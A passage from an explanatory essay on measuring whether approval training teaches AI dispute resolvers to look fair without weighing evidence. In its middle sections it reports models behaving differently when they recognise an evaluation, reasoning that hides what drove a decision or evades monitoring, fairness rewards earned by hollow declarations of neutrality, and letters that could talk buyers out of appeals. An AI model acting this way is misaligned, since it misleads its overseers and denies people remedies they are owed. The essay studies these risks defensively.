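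The last two columns are closely related in this design because each dispute has two versions with opposite right answers. An AI that never changes its ruling is right in exactly one version of each dispute, and an AI that changes its ruling correctly in 90 per cent of pairs is right in 95 per cent of cases. In ordinary disputes the two measures need not be closely related. If 80 per cent of claims of $100 or more have no merit, an AI that refuses them all will be right 80 per cent of the time without considering the evidence.

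### Comparing a model before and after approval training

The crossed experiment shows what people give credit for, but not how training changes a model. To measure that change, researchers need to compare the same model just before approval training and afterwards. Both versions decide the same new disputes under the same instructions. People who took no part in the training then rate the letters without knowing which version wrote them.

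| Perceived fairness | Effect of evidence on rulings | Correct rulings in ordinary disputes | What training did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | No change, or falls | No change, or fall | Taught the appearance of fairness |
| Rises | Rises | Rise | Improved the procedure, perhaps along with its appearance |
| No change | Rises | Rise | Improved the procedure without people noticing |
| No change | No change | No change | Neither |
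| Any result | No change | Rise | Taught the model to guess better |

When ratings and substance both rise, the crossed experiment can help separate the causes. Suppose training raises the share of letters with cues from 40 to 95 per cent, and the share of rulings that change with the evidence from 60 to 65 per cent. Based on the effects in the invented example, the extra cues should raise the average rating by 0.88 points (0.55 × 1.6). The greater use of evidence should raise it by about 0.02 points, because an increase of 90 percentage points raised the rating by 0.4. If the average rating rises by 0.9 points, nearly all of the increase comes from the cues, even though the procedure also improved slightly.

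This calculation assumes that the cues work as well in the model's own letters as in the researchers'. A more direct check is to remove the thanks, restatements and assurances from both versions' letters and have new people rate what remains. If the trained model's advantage disappears, it came from the cues.

Ten thousand letters from a single trained model can describe that model precisely, but it is only one result of training. A conclusion about approval training in general requires several training runs, preferably with different groups of raters, and comparison copies trained on correct decisions.

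### Who should judge, and when?

Approval training often relies on observers, so their ratings are the best guide to what it would reward. Ratings from the parties to the decision show how it affects them. Researchers can have both groups rate the same letters.

Research on professionals suggests that the two groups may respond to similar things. MacCoun reports that lawyers in New Jersey's arbitration programme thought the process was fairer than their clients did, but both gave more weight to how they were treated than to the money. In a study of tax audits, dignified treatment influenced both taxpayers and their professional representatives, though the representatives were more sensitive to the outcome. Unlike a paid rater, however, a lawyer has a client in the case and knows its history.

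Timing matters because before a ruling people tend to judge a procedure by the outcome they hope for, and afterwards by how they were treated. Researchers could put the cues in an acknowledgement sent before the ruling, then ask some participants to rate the procedure's fairness at that point and others after the ruling. Early ratings can't reflect who won, while later ones are closer to what a company would collect from its customers. Each participant should give only one rating, because someone who has already called a procedure fair may want to stay consistent.

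### Choosing the questions

A single question about whether the process was "fair" leaves people to decide what that means. MacCoun notes that almost all studies of procedural justice ask several questions about each concept, and test statistically whether concepts that differ in theory also differ in people's answers. This is necessary because judgments of procedure and outcome are correlated (0.64 in a 2001 meta-analysis by Hauenstein and colleagues). One established scale, published by Jason Colquitt in 2001, has separate questions on the procedure, the outcome, personal treatment and explanations.

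If these questions are combined into one score and half of them concern politeness, courteous letters will score well almost by definition. The main score should therefore come from questions about neutrality, the use of evidence and the chance to correct mistakes, with questions about respect reported separately.

Scales designed for AI are less developed. *Perceived Fairness and the Machine Learning Development Process* (Mishra and Khazanchi, 2025) proposes that perceived fairness consists of transparency, accountability and representativeness, drawing partly on focus groups with nine developers. It leaves the questionnaire to future work. A person also can't judge several of its criteria, such as accuracy and correctability, from one letter.

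*The Social Sycophancy Scale* is a useful model for building a better scale. It started with 30 statements about a chatbot and ended with eight, such as "Appeared eager to please A", after studies with 877 people. The researchers checked that chatbots told to flatter users scored higher than chatbots told to challenge them. In the first study the chatbots rarely disagreed with anyone, so statements about disagreement became useful only when later studies included chatbots that did. The researchers also dropped statements about sincerity because they gave unstable results. Research on fairness could have the same problem, since sincerity seems to matter there.

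The mock marketplace could test a fairness scale in the same way, because the researchers know which letters contain cues and which rulings used the evidence. A scale that can't detect cues is probably a poor measure of perceived fairness. If it detects only cues, the reason may be how people judge fairness rather than a fault in the scale.

### Sample size and claims of "no change"

Suppose ratings have a standard deviation (σ) of 1.5 points within each condition. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of δ points between two groups at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group needs about

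n = 15.7 × σ² / δ²

people. For the 1.6-point effect of cues, 14 people per group are enough. For the 0.4-point effect of using submissions, each group needs about 220, or 440 in total. The same 440 people can serve for both comparisons because the design is crossed.

A study of 60 people would almost certainly detect the effect of cues but would have only about a one-in-six chance of detecting the effect of using submissions. The researchers might then wrongly report that people don't notice substance. Testing whether cues make people less sensitive to substance is even harder, and would take about 1,770 people if using submissions raised ratings by 0.4 points less when cues were present. These figures assume that each person rates one letter, because several ratings from the same person would not be independent.

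Researchers need an equivalence test to claim that training left the use of evidence unchanged. Wang and colleagues' study of job seekers used such a test, which required the whole 90 per cent confidence interval to fall within 5 percentage points of zero.

Suppose reversing the evidence changes 70 per cent of rulings before training and 71 per cent afterwards. With 200 pairs of disputes for each version of the model, the confidence interval for the difference runs from −6.5 to +8.5 points, so a real improvement is still possible. With 1,500 pairs, it runs from −1.7 to +3.7 points, which is narrow enough to support a claim of no meaningful change. Researchers can usually afford this many pairs because the AI's rulings cost much less to collect than human ratings.

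### When people disagree about the right ruling

Nobody can score some of the AI's rulings as simply right or wrong. For example, a seller might describe a scratched camera as in "good condition" when the policy doesn't say how many scratches that allows. Researchers could have a panel of experts decide each case and report how many agreed with the AI, but a majority of experts can be wrong.

When people disagree about who should win a dispute, the effect of submissions is easier to measure, because they can often still agree on which way a new fact should count. A buyer's photograph showing deeper scratches, for example, should make a refund more likely. Experts can specify the expected direction before seeing any rulings, and researchers can then run the dispute many times with and without the deeper scratches to see whether refunds become more common. This shows whether the buyer's evidence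 can help her, though not whether the AI gives it the right weight.

### Can an AI replace the human raters?

Researchers often save time and money by asking a language model to judge in place of people. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested this on summaries of public opinion. Its dataset, DeliberationBank, contains 3,000 opinions from people in the United States on ten questions about topics including tariffs and tipping. Five language models wrote 750 summaries of these opinions. A different group of people then completed 4,500 evaluations, in which they wrote their own opinion before rating a summary for representativeness, informativeness, neutrality and suitability for policymaking.

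When language models rated the same summaries under the same guidelines, their correlations with the human ratings never exceeded 0.4. A small model that the researchers trained on human ratings averaged about 0.48, compared with about 0.20 for the next best judge. The trained model had an advantage because the test covered the same ten questions as its training. Each item also had only one human rater, so some of the disagreement reflects ordinary differences between people. Even so, the trained model's result suggests that the human ratings contained predictable patterns that the other judges missed.

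The trained judge was less reliable on representativeness, the measure closest to voice. The judge and the human raters each ranked the five models that wrote the summaries. The rank correlation between them was 1.00 for informativeness but 0.60 for representativeness, and a random ranking would reach at least 0.60 about 18 per cent of the time.

The human ratings are also limited because the raters had not contributed to the summaries. A high score for representativeness means that a summary resembled the rater's view, but it can't show that anyone considered what the rater had to say.

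DeliberationBank also shows how far perception can differ from measurement. For each of two questions, the researchers collected 1,000 opinions and asked participants whether their view differed from that of most Americans. They also used software to identify opinions with unusual content. Fewer than 10 per cent of the people in either the self-identified group or the software-identified group were in both. The summaries represented each group slightly less well than everybody else, by up to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1.

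The method partly explains the small overlap. On tariffs, the software searched separately among supporters, opponents and neutral respondents, so it found people with unusual reasons rather than unpopular positions. The trained judge also produced the representativeness scores, and its errors may explain some of the gap.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites CounselBench, a benchmark with 2,000 expert evaluations, in which AI judges consistently overrated models' answers and overlooked safety problems. This would matter in the refund experiment if the judges overrated courteous letters more than curt ones. The choice of judge can also change the result. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised the accuracy of mistaken AI judges from 3.5 to 20.2 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Pro but lowered it from 16.7 to 5.6 per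 cent with GPT-5.2.

AI judges are better suited to identifying cues than to rating perceived fairness. Language models using the Social Sycophancy Scale reliably distinguished highly sycophantic chatbots from less sycophantic ones. In the refund experiment, an AI could record whether each letter contains thanks, a restatement or an assurance, and people could check a sample. People have to provide the ratings of perceived fairness, because it is what people say about a procedure.

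### Can the model tell that it is in an experiment?

A model may change its behaviour if it works out what a test is for. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in safety evaluations and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the test's correct purpose shifted its success rate substantially, and telling it an incorrect purpose shifted the rate substantially in the opposite direction.

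peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, reported a large effect from a single line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. With that line, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took an improper shortcut in 7 per cent of runs instead of 34 per cent. The previous version, Fable 5.1, hardly changed, going from 57 to 53 per cent. The post calls these results very tentative, and they come from one task chosen because it seemed likely to show a difference. The line also hints at what the benchmark measures, so the result may be compatible with what Hsu and Arnesen found.

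Researchers can make the test less obvious by using past disputes and avoiding explicit group labels. They can also add a line to some disputes saying that the test measures courtesy, and to others saying that it measures the use of evidence. If the added line changes how often the evidence affects the ruling, the model's results in the experiment may not predict how it treats ordinary customers. This check is especially important after training, because training may have taught the model to recognise tests.

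Reading a model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable way to find out what affected its ruling. Drawing on its pre-release tests, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In the technical report on those tests, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

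One of these properties is a model's need to write out its working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems without writing any steps, including ones that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models in the tests had managed only problems that would take about six minutes. Comparing two serial numbers is much easier, so a model could decide a refund dispute without mentioning the video in its reasoning. Recent models were also better at leaving out specified content when told to, though AISI gave no figures for how often they do this in ordinary use.

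OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over what it writes in its reasoning. If approval training has this effect, the model might start to mention the evidence more often without giving it more weight. Comparing its reasoning before and after training would then be misleading.

Researchers can avoid this difficulty by changing the evidence, though written reasoning can still suggest what to test. For instance, if the reasoning for several refusals mentions the price, they can vary the price and see whether the rulings change.

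### Is it ethical to ignore people for research?

Half the participants in the mock marketplace receive a hearing that the researchers have arranged to ignore, and half of those get a letter falsely claiming that their hearing was considered. Lind, Kanfer and Earley avoided this deception by telling students that the decision was final before inviting them to speak. The researchers can't do that here because they are studying what participants believe when nobody tells them whether the hearing can affect the decision.

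The researchers can limit the harm by keeping the stakes low, paying everyone the full $10 at the end, explaining what happened and letting people withdraw their data. An ethics committee should review the plan first. Participants could also agree in advance that the ruling in some disputes may not depend on what they send, without knowing which disputes. This would probably make them more suspicious and reduce the effect of the cues, but it would make their consent more meaningful. Where observers' ratings are enough, the researchers can show observers letters about invented disputes, so that nobody's real case is ignored.

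None of these precautions would justify running the full experiment on real customers. A buyer who believed a false assurance might miss the deadline for an appeal and lose $180 before anyone told her the truth. A marketplace could randomly vary the courtesy of its letters, as long as it decided every case on the evidence. This would show how much courtesy affects ratings when real money is at stake. Researchers would use the mock marketplace to measure what happens when nobody considers the evidence.

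The findings could also help a company that wants fewer complaints, like the insurance executive who asked MacCoun for advice. If courtesy raises ratings four times as much as using the evidence does, the company has a reason to spend money on courtesy. But it could learn this from its own customer surveys, while regulators and consumer groups may need published research to know what to look for.

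## Can training reward being fair instead?

Developers could also reward a model in training based on the tests in which an auditor swaps the roles or changes the evidence. They could show raters more of each case, tell the reward model what influenced a ruling, or score the assistant's reasoning for fairness. Researchers have tested methods like these on sycophancy, misleading explanations and bias between groups. Nobody appears to have used them to train a model that decides disputes and then measured whether the parties' evidence had more influence on its rulings, so using them for refund disputes is still a proposal.

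### Showing raters more of the case

Developers could show raters the correct ruling beside each letter, at least where the facts and the policy settle the dispute. In the invented example with refund letters, the reward model gave cues about three times as much weight as a correct decision. If every rater knew the correct ruling, a correct decision would get twice as much weight as cues. The same training would then raise the share of correct decisions in hard disputes from 5 per cent to over 99 per cent, instead of to 21 per cent. Nearly every letter would still contain cues, but the ruling would rarely be wrong. This assumes that the reward model can recognise a correct ruling in a new dispute as reliably as an informed rater can, which may be the hardest part to achieve. Developers would also have to pay experts to determine the correct rulings.

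A developer who knows the right answer can still miss a bad rule that often produces it. To catch such a rule, the developer could give the AI two files that differ only in the decisive evidence and reward it only if it ruled correctly on both. An AI following the $100 rule would then get no reward. The developer could also present each file from the seller's side and require the same winner. Each reward would require at least two rulings, and someone would have to write the altered evidence.

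*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) describes a way to reduce sycophancy by training a model on pairs of multiple-choice questions. The two questions are the same, except that one adds that the user prefers a particular wrong answer. The model is trained to answer both as it answered the plain version. This needs no raters, but it only teaches the model to ignore irrelevant pressure. An AI with a $100 rule already ignores what the user prefers, so this training would not change the rule.

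A reward can score these faults separately. In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin and Fox (2026) argue that a single score does not distinguish giving way to pressure from ignoring the evidence. Their reward has five terms, including one for resisting pressure and one for fidelity to the material in the prompt. Training reduced sycophancy in all five models they tried, by up to 17 points on a test with a kind of pressure not used in training. The $100 rule would score well on resisting pressure and badly on fidelity to the evidence.

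Instructions can achieve something similar without training. In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) had models consider how they would answer if the user had suggested the opposite. This nearly eliminated the effect of the user's framing, and the models still responded to genuine evidence. Telling them not to be sycophantic helped less and sometimes backfired.

In *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tried to account for the people whom raters never hear from. Given a user's account of a conflict, a frozen copy of the model picks three other people whom the advice could affect. It then predicts whether the user and each of these people would accept or veto each of ten possible replies. Training favours replies that it predicts nobody would veto. With Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the share of retold disputes in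 which the model cleared both sides fell from 62.9 to 26.6 per cent.

That is less impressive than it sounds, because only about half the disputes got consistent verdicts, which is what tossing a coin would produce. The trained model blamed both sides about as often as it cleared both. On single posts, it matched the forum's verdicts better than any alternative the researchers tried, but it also blamed more people whom the forum had cleared. The method takes a lot of computation because it needs many generated replies per prompt, although the researchers could reuse the data to train a model four times as large.

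It would also need changing for refunds, because the buyer has a reason to veto a refusal and the seller has a reason to veto a refund. If the simulated loser would accept a decision only when it came with a courteous letter, training would reward the courtesy.

Raters could also judge an answer after seeing its consequences. *RLHS* (2025) proposes simulating those consequences for raters, because the answer itself may have distorted what they expect to happen. It finds in a theoretical analysis that hindsight generally reduces misalignment. A rater who approved of a courteous refusal might reconsider after learning that a repair shop had confirmed the jammed shutter. But if the simulated buyer accepts the refusal and moves on, hindsight could make it look even better.

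### Telling the reward model what drove the answer

A reward model given only the refund letter can't tell whether the video affected the decision. Ferreira and colleagues propose running each case twice. In their maths experiment, they gave the model a solution it was told not to use, then swapped in an unrelated one and asked again. If the answer changed, they added a sentence to the original response admitting that the model had used the solution, and the reward model scored the response with that sentence included.

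They repeated this with sentences in which the model had to choose "he" or "she" without relying on job stereotypes. Here the second version replaced the job with a neutral word such as "person". They also tried a narrower rule that added the admission only if the forbidden information had produced the correct solution or the stereotypical pronoun.

The table gives the percentage of misleading explanations, meaning those that hid the model's reliance on the forbidden information. The percentages are based on what the model did in a majority of 16 attempts.

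| Training | Maths, smaller reward model | Maths, larger reward model | Pronouns, smaller reward model | Pronouns, larger reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6 | 27.6 | 12.7 | 12.7 |
| Ordinary reward | 35.8 | 39.0 | 12.4 | 26.0 |
| Admission whenever the answer changes | 33.5 | 34.6 | 3.5 | 11.1 |
| Admission under the narrower rule | 29.9 | 34.3 | 4.4 | 15.2 |

The admissions reduced misleading explanations in all eight of these comparisons, and in 14 of 16 when the researchers also counted the model's single most likely answers. But in maths, the rates in the table stayed higher than before training. The reduction in maths came from answers that depended on the solution less often. The model didn't become more candid, since there was no problem on which most of its attempts admitted using the solution.

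A marketplace would need to reverse the method, because it wants its AI to use the evidence. It could rerun each case with the decisive part of the video changed. If the ruling stayed the same when it should have changed, the marketplace could add a sentence to the letter, before the reward model scores it, saying that the video had made no difference. If the letter also claimed that the AI had weighed the evidence carefully, the reward model could penalize the contradiction. This check would double the number of rulings and cover only the evidence that developers thought to change. Ferreira and colleagues tested their version on one model with 8 billion parameters.

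### Rewarding fair reasoning

*Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models* scores the reasoning itself. GPT-4o-mini labelled 255,000 steps of reasoning as biased or unbiased. Its labels matched those of human annotators on 75 per cent of a sample, while the humans agreed with each other on 88 per cent. The researchers trained a small model to predict the labels. For each case, they sampled 32 chains of reasoning, averaged the scores of the steps in each, and gave the fairer chains more weight in a vote on the decision. When the task was to predict whether defendants would reoffend, this method narrowed the gap in false alarms between African American and white defendants by 25 to 75 per cent without reducing accuracy.

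The paper's examples suggest that superficial signs of fairness could earn such a reward. A step declaring that the defendant's age, race and sex were "neutral factors" scored 0.97 out of 1. Every step counts equally, whether or not it affected the decision. In one pair of examples, reasoning that mentioned a racial stereotype but relied on other facts scored 0.744, while reasoning that used the stereotype in its conclusion scored 0.745.

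This does limited harm when the scores only weight a vote, because the deciding model never learns what scores well. If a developer trained the model on the scores, the model could raise its score by declaring its neutrality more often. The loan model that favoured Canadians never gave nationality as a reason, so its reasoning would probably have scored well too.

Rewarding a neutral stance has a similar flaw. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained a comparison model to prefer neutral replies. When users described harmful conduct, it took an explicit position in only 0.6 per cent of replies, and it accepted users' framing and validated their feelings more often than the model trained on vetoes. It told a user who admitted cheating on a girlfriend that the user's feelings were valid. A developer who rewards fair-sounding reasoning therefore also needs to test whether the rulings respond to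 evidence.

### The risk of penalising courtesy

A developer might subtract points for cues that mislead raters, but such a penalty can make a model less accurate. Lamparth and colleagues tested a length penalty on a small Llama model. Training without the penalty barely changed the model's expressed confidence or factual accuracy. As the researchers strengthened the penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens and expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56 to 41 per cent. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change, so a developer who checked only that test and the length would have thought the penalty had worked.

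Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. They prove that scores on a fixed set of answers can't show whether a correction has removed a bias or moved it to another feature, even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every answer. To find out, the developer has to optimise against the altered reward and examine the resulting answers, tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. They surveyed 30 published corrections and found none with enough reported results to show that it had removed a bias.

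A penalty on courtesy might therefore produce letters that sound more certain, with phrases such as "the evidence clearly does not support a refund". These could discourage a buyer from appealing more than sympathy would. A penalty on restating arguments could stop the AI from comparing the serial numbers, if summarising the seller's message is what leads it to do so. The buyer would also lose a way to spot misunderstandings. These are guesses, because nobody seems to have tested either penalty.

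Colder writing doesn't have to make a model less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five models on warmer versions of ordinary replies, which raised their error rates by 7.4 percentage points on average. When they trained two of the models on colder versions instead, the change in errors ranged from a 3-point increase to a 13-point decrease. But these models learned by imitating examples, whereas a penalty would leave the rest of a flawed reward in place, which a model could still exploit.

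Removing courtesy may harm people more than it harms accuracy, because respect has value in itself. In *FIGS*, instructions to put accuracy first cut Gemini 3.8 Flash's sycophancy failures from 64.4 to 7.4 per cent, but in a separate set of conversations, failures to properly acknowledge users' feelings and circumstances rose from 5.5 to 41.8 per cent. Instructions that also asked for proportionate warmth cut sycophancy failures to 24.9 per cent and kept failures of acknowledgement at or below their original rate. Those instructions were tuned to the study's own scoring rules, so they may work less well elsewhere.

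People also appreciate courtesy from someone who tells them they are wrong. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite forum replies that blamed the person asking, so that they engaged more with that person's perspective. The verdict stayed the same in 97.9 per cent of the rewrites, but they scored higher on standard measures of sycophancy. In an experiment, 200 participants rated such rewrites of human replies 1.5 points higher than the originals on a seven-point scale, but rewrites of AI replies only 0.13 points higher. The overall preference held even among participants who thought the person asking was in the wrong, so sympathy with that person doesn't explain it. Training that penalises high scores on the standard sycophancy measures would therefore penalise honest replies for being considerate.

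Telling a model to be more receptive can make it defer more to the user. Isley and colleagues largely avoided this by first anchoring the model to its independent judgment. A marketplace could similarly have one system record a ruling before another writes the letter. The developer would train the deciding system only on its rulings, so a courteous letter couldn't raise its score for a bad ruling. The letter-writing system could be polite but would lose points for false statements, such as claiming to have weighed a video that the logs show the AI never opened.

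### Changing the examples

Yang and colleagues argue that developers should choose fine-tuning examples more carefully, because much of a model's sycophancy is already present after training on them, but they have not tested this. The datasets that most strongly activated the pattern they associated with agreement often involved personas and words such as "pleased" and "glad". Filtering out such words might remove courtesy but leave empty assurances.

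A better filter for refund letters would remove those that claim to have weighed the evidence but cite none. Developers could also add pairs of letters in which a different serial number changes both the ruling and the stated reason. Filtering alone may not be enough, since *FIGS* cites two 2026 studies in which training on carefully filtered data still produced sycophancy.

### Appeals that can succeed

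A marketplace can correct its AI's unfair rulings without retraining it by letting people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn them. The reviewer has to examine the evidence independently, because even minimal human review can reassure people. Publishing the share of appeals that succeed would show outsiders whether reviewers ever disagree with the AI. This proposal has not been tested as a safeguard against the effects of training on human approval.

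A reversal rate can also hide the harm that courtesy does. Suppose 200 of every 1,000 refusals are wrong. After a curt letter, half of the wrongly refused buyers and a tenth of the correctly refused ones appeal. A courteous letter reduces appeals from both groups by 60 per cent. Reviewers reverse 90 per cent of the wrong refusals they see and 5 per cent of the correct ones.

| Per 1,000 refusals | Curt letters | Courteous letters |
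|---|---|---|
| Appeals | 180 | 72 |
| Refusals reversed | 94 | 38 |
| Reversal rate | 52% | 52% |
| Wrong refusals left standing | 110 | 164 |

The reversal rate is the same, but the courteous letters leave 54 more buyers without the refunds they are owed. The marketplace should also publish the number of appeals and have reviewers re-examine a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed. Re-examining them would take reviewers' time but would also supply correct rulings for training. The marketplace shouldn't reward the AI for a low reversal rate, because the AI could earn that reward by writing letters that talk buyers out of appealing.
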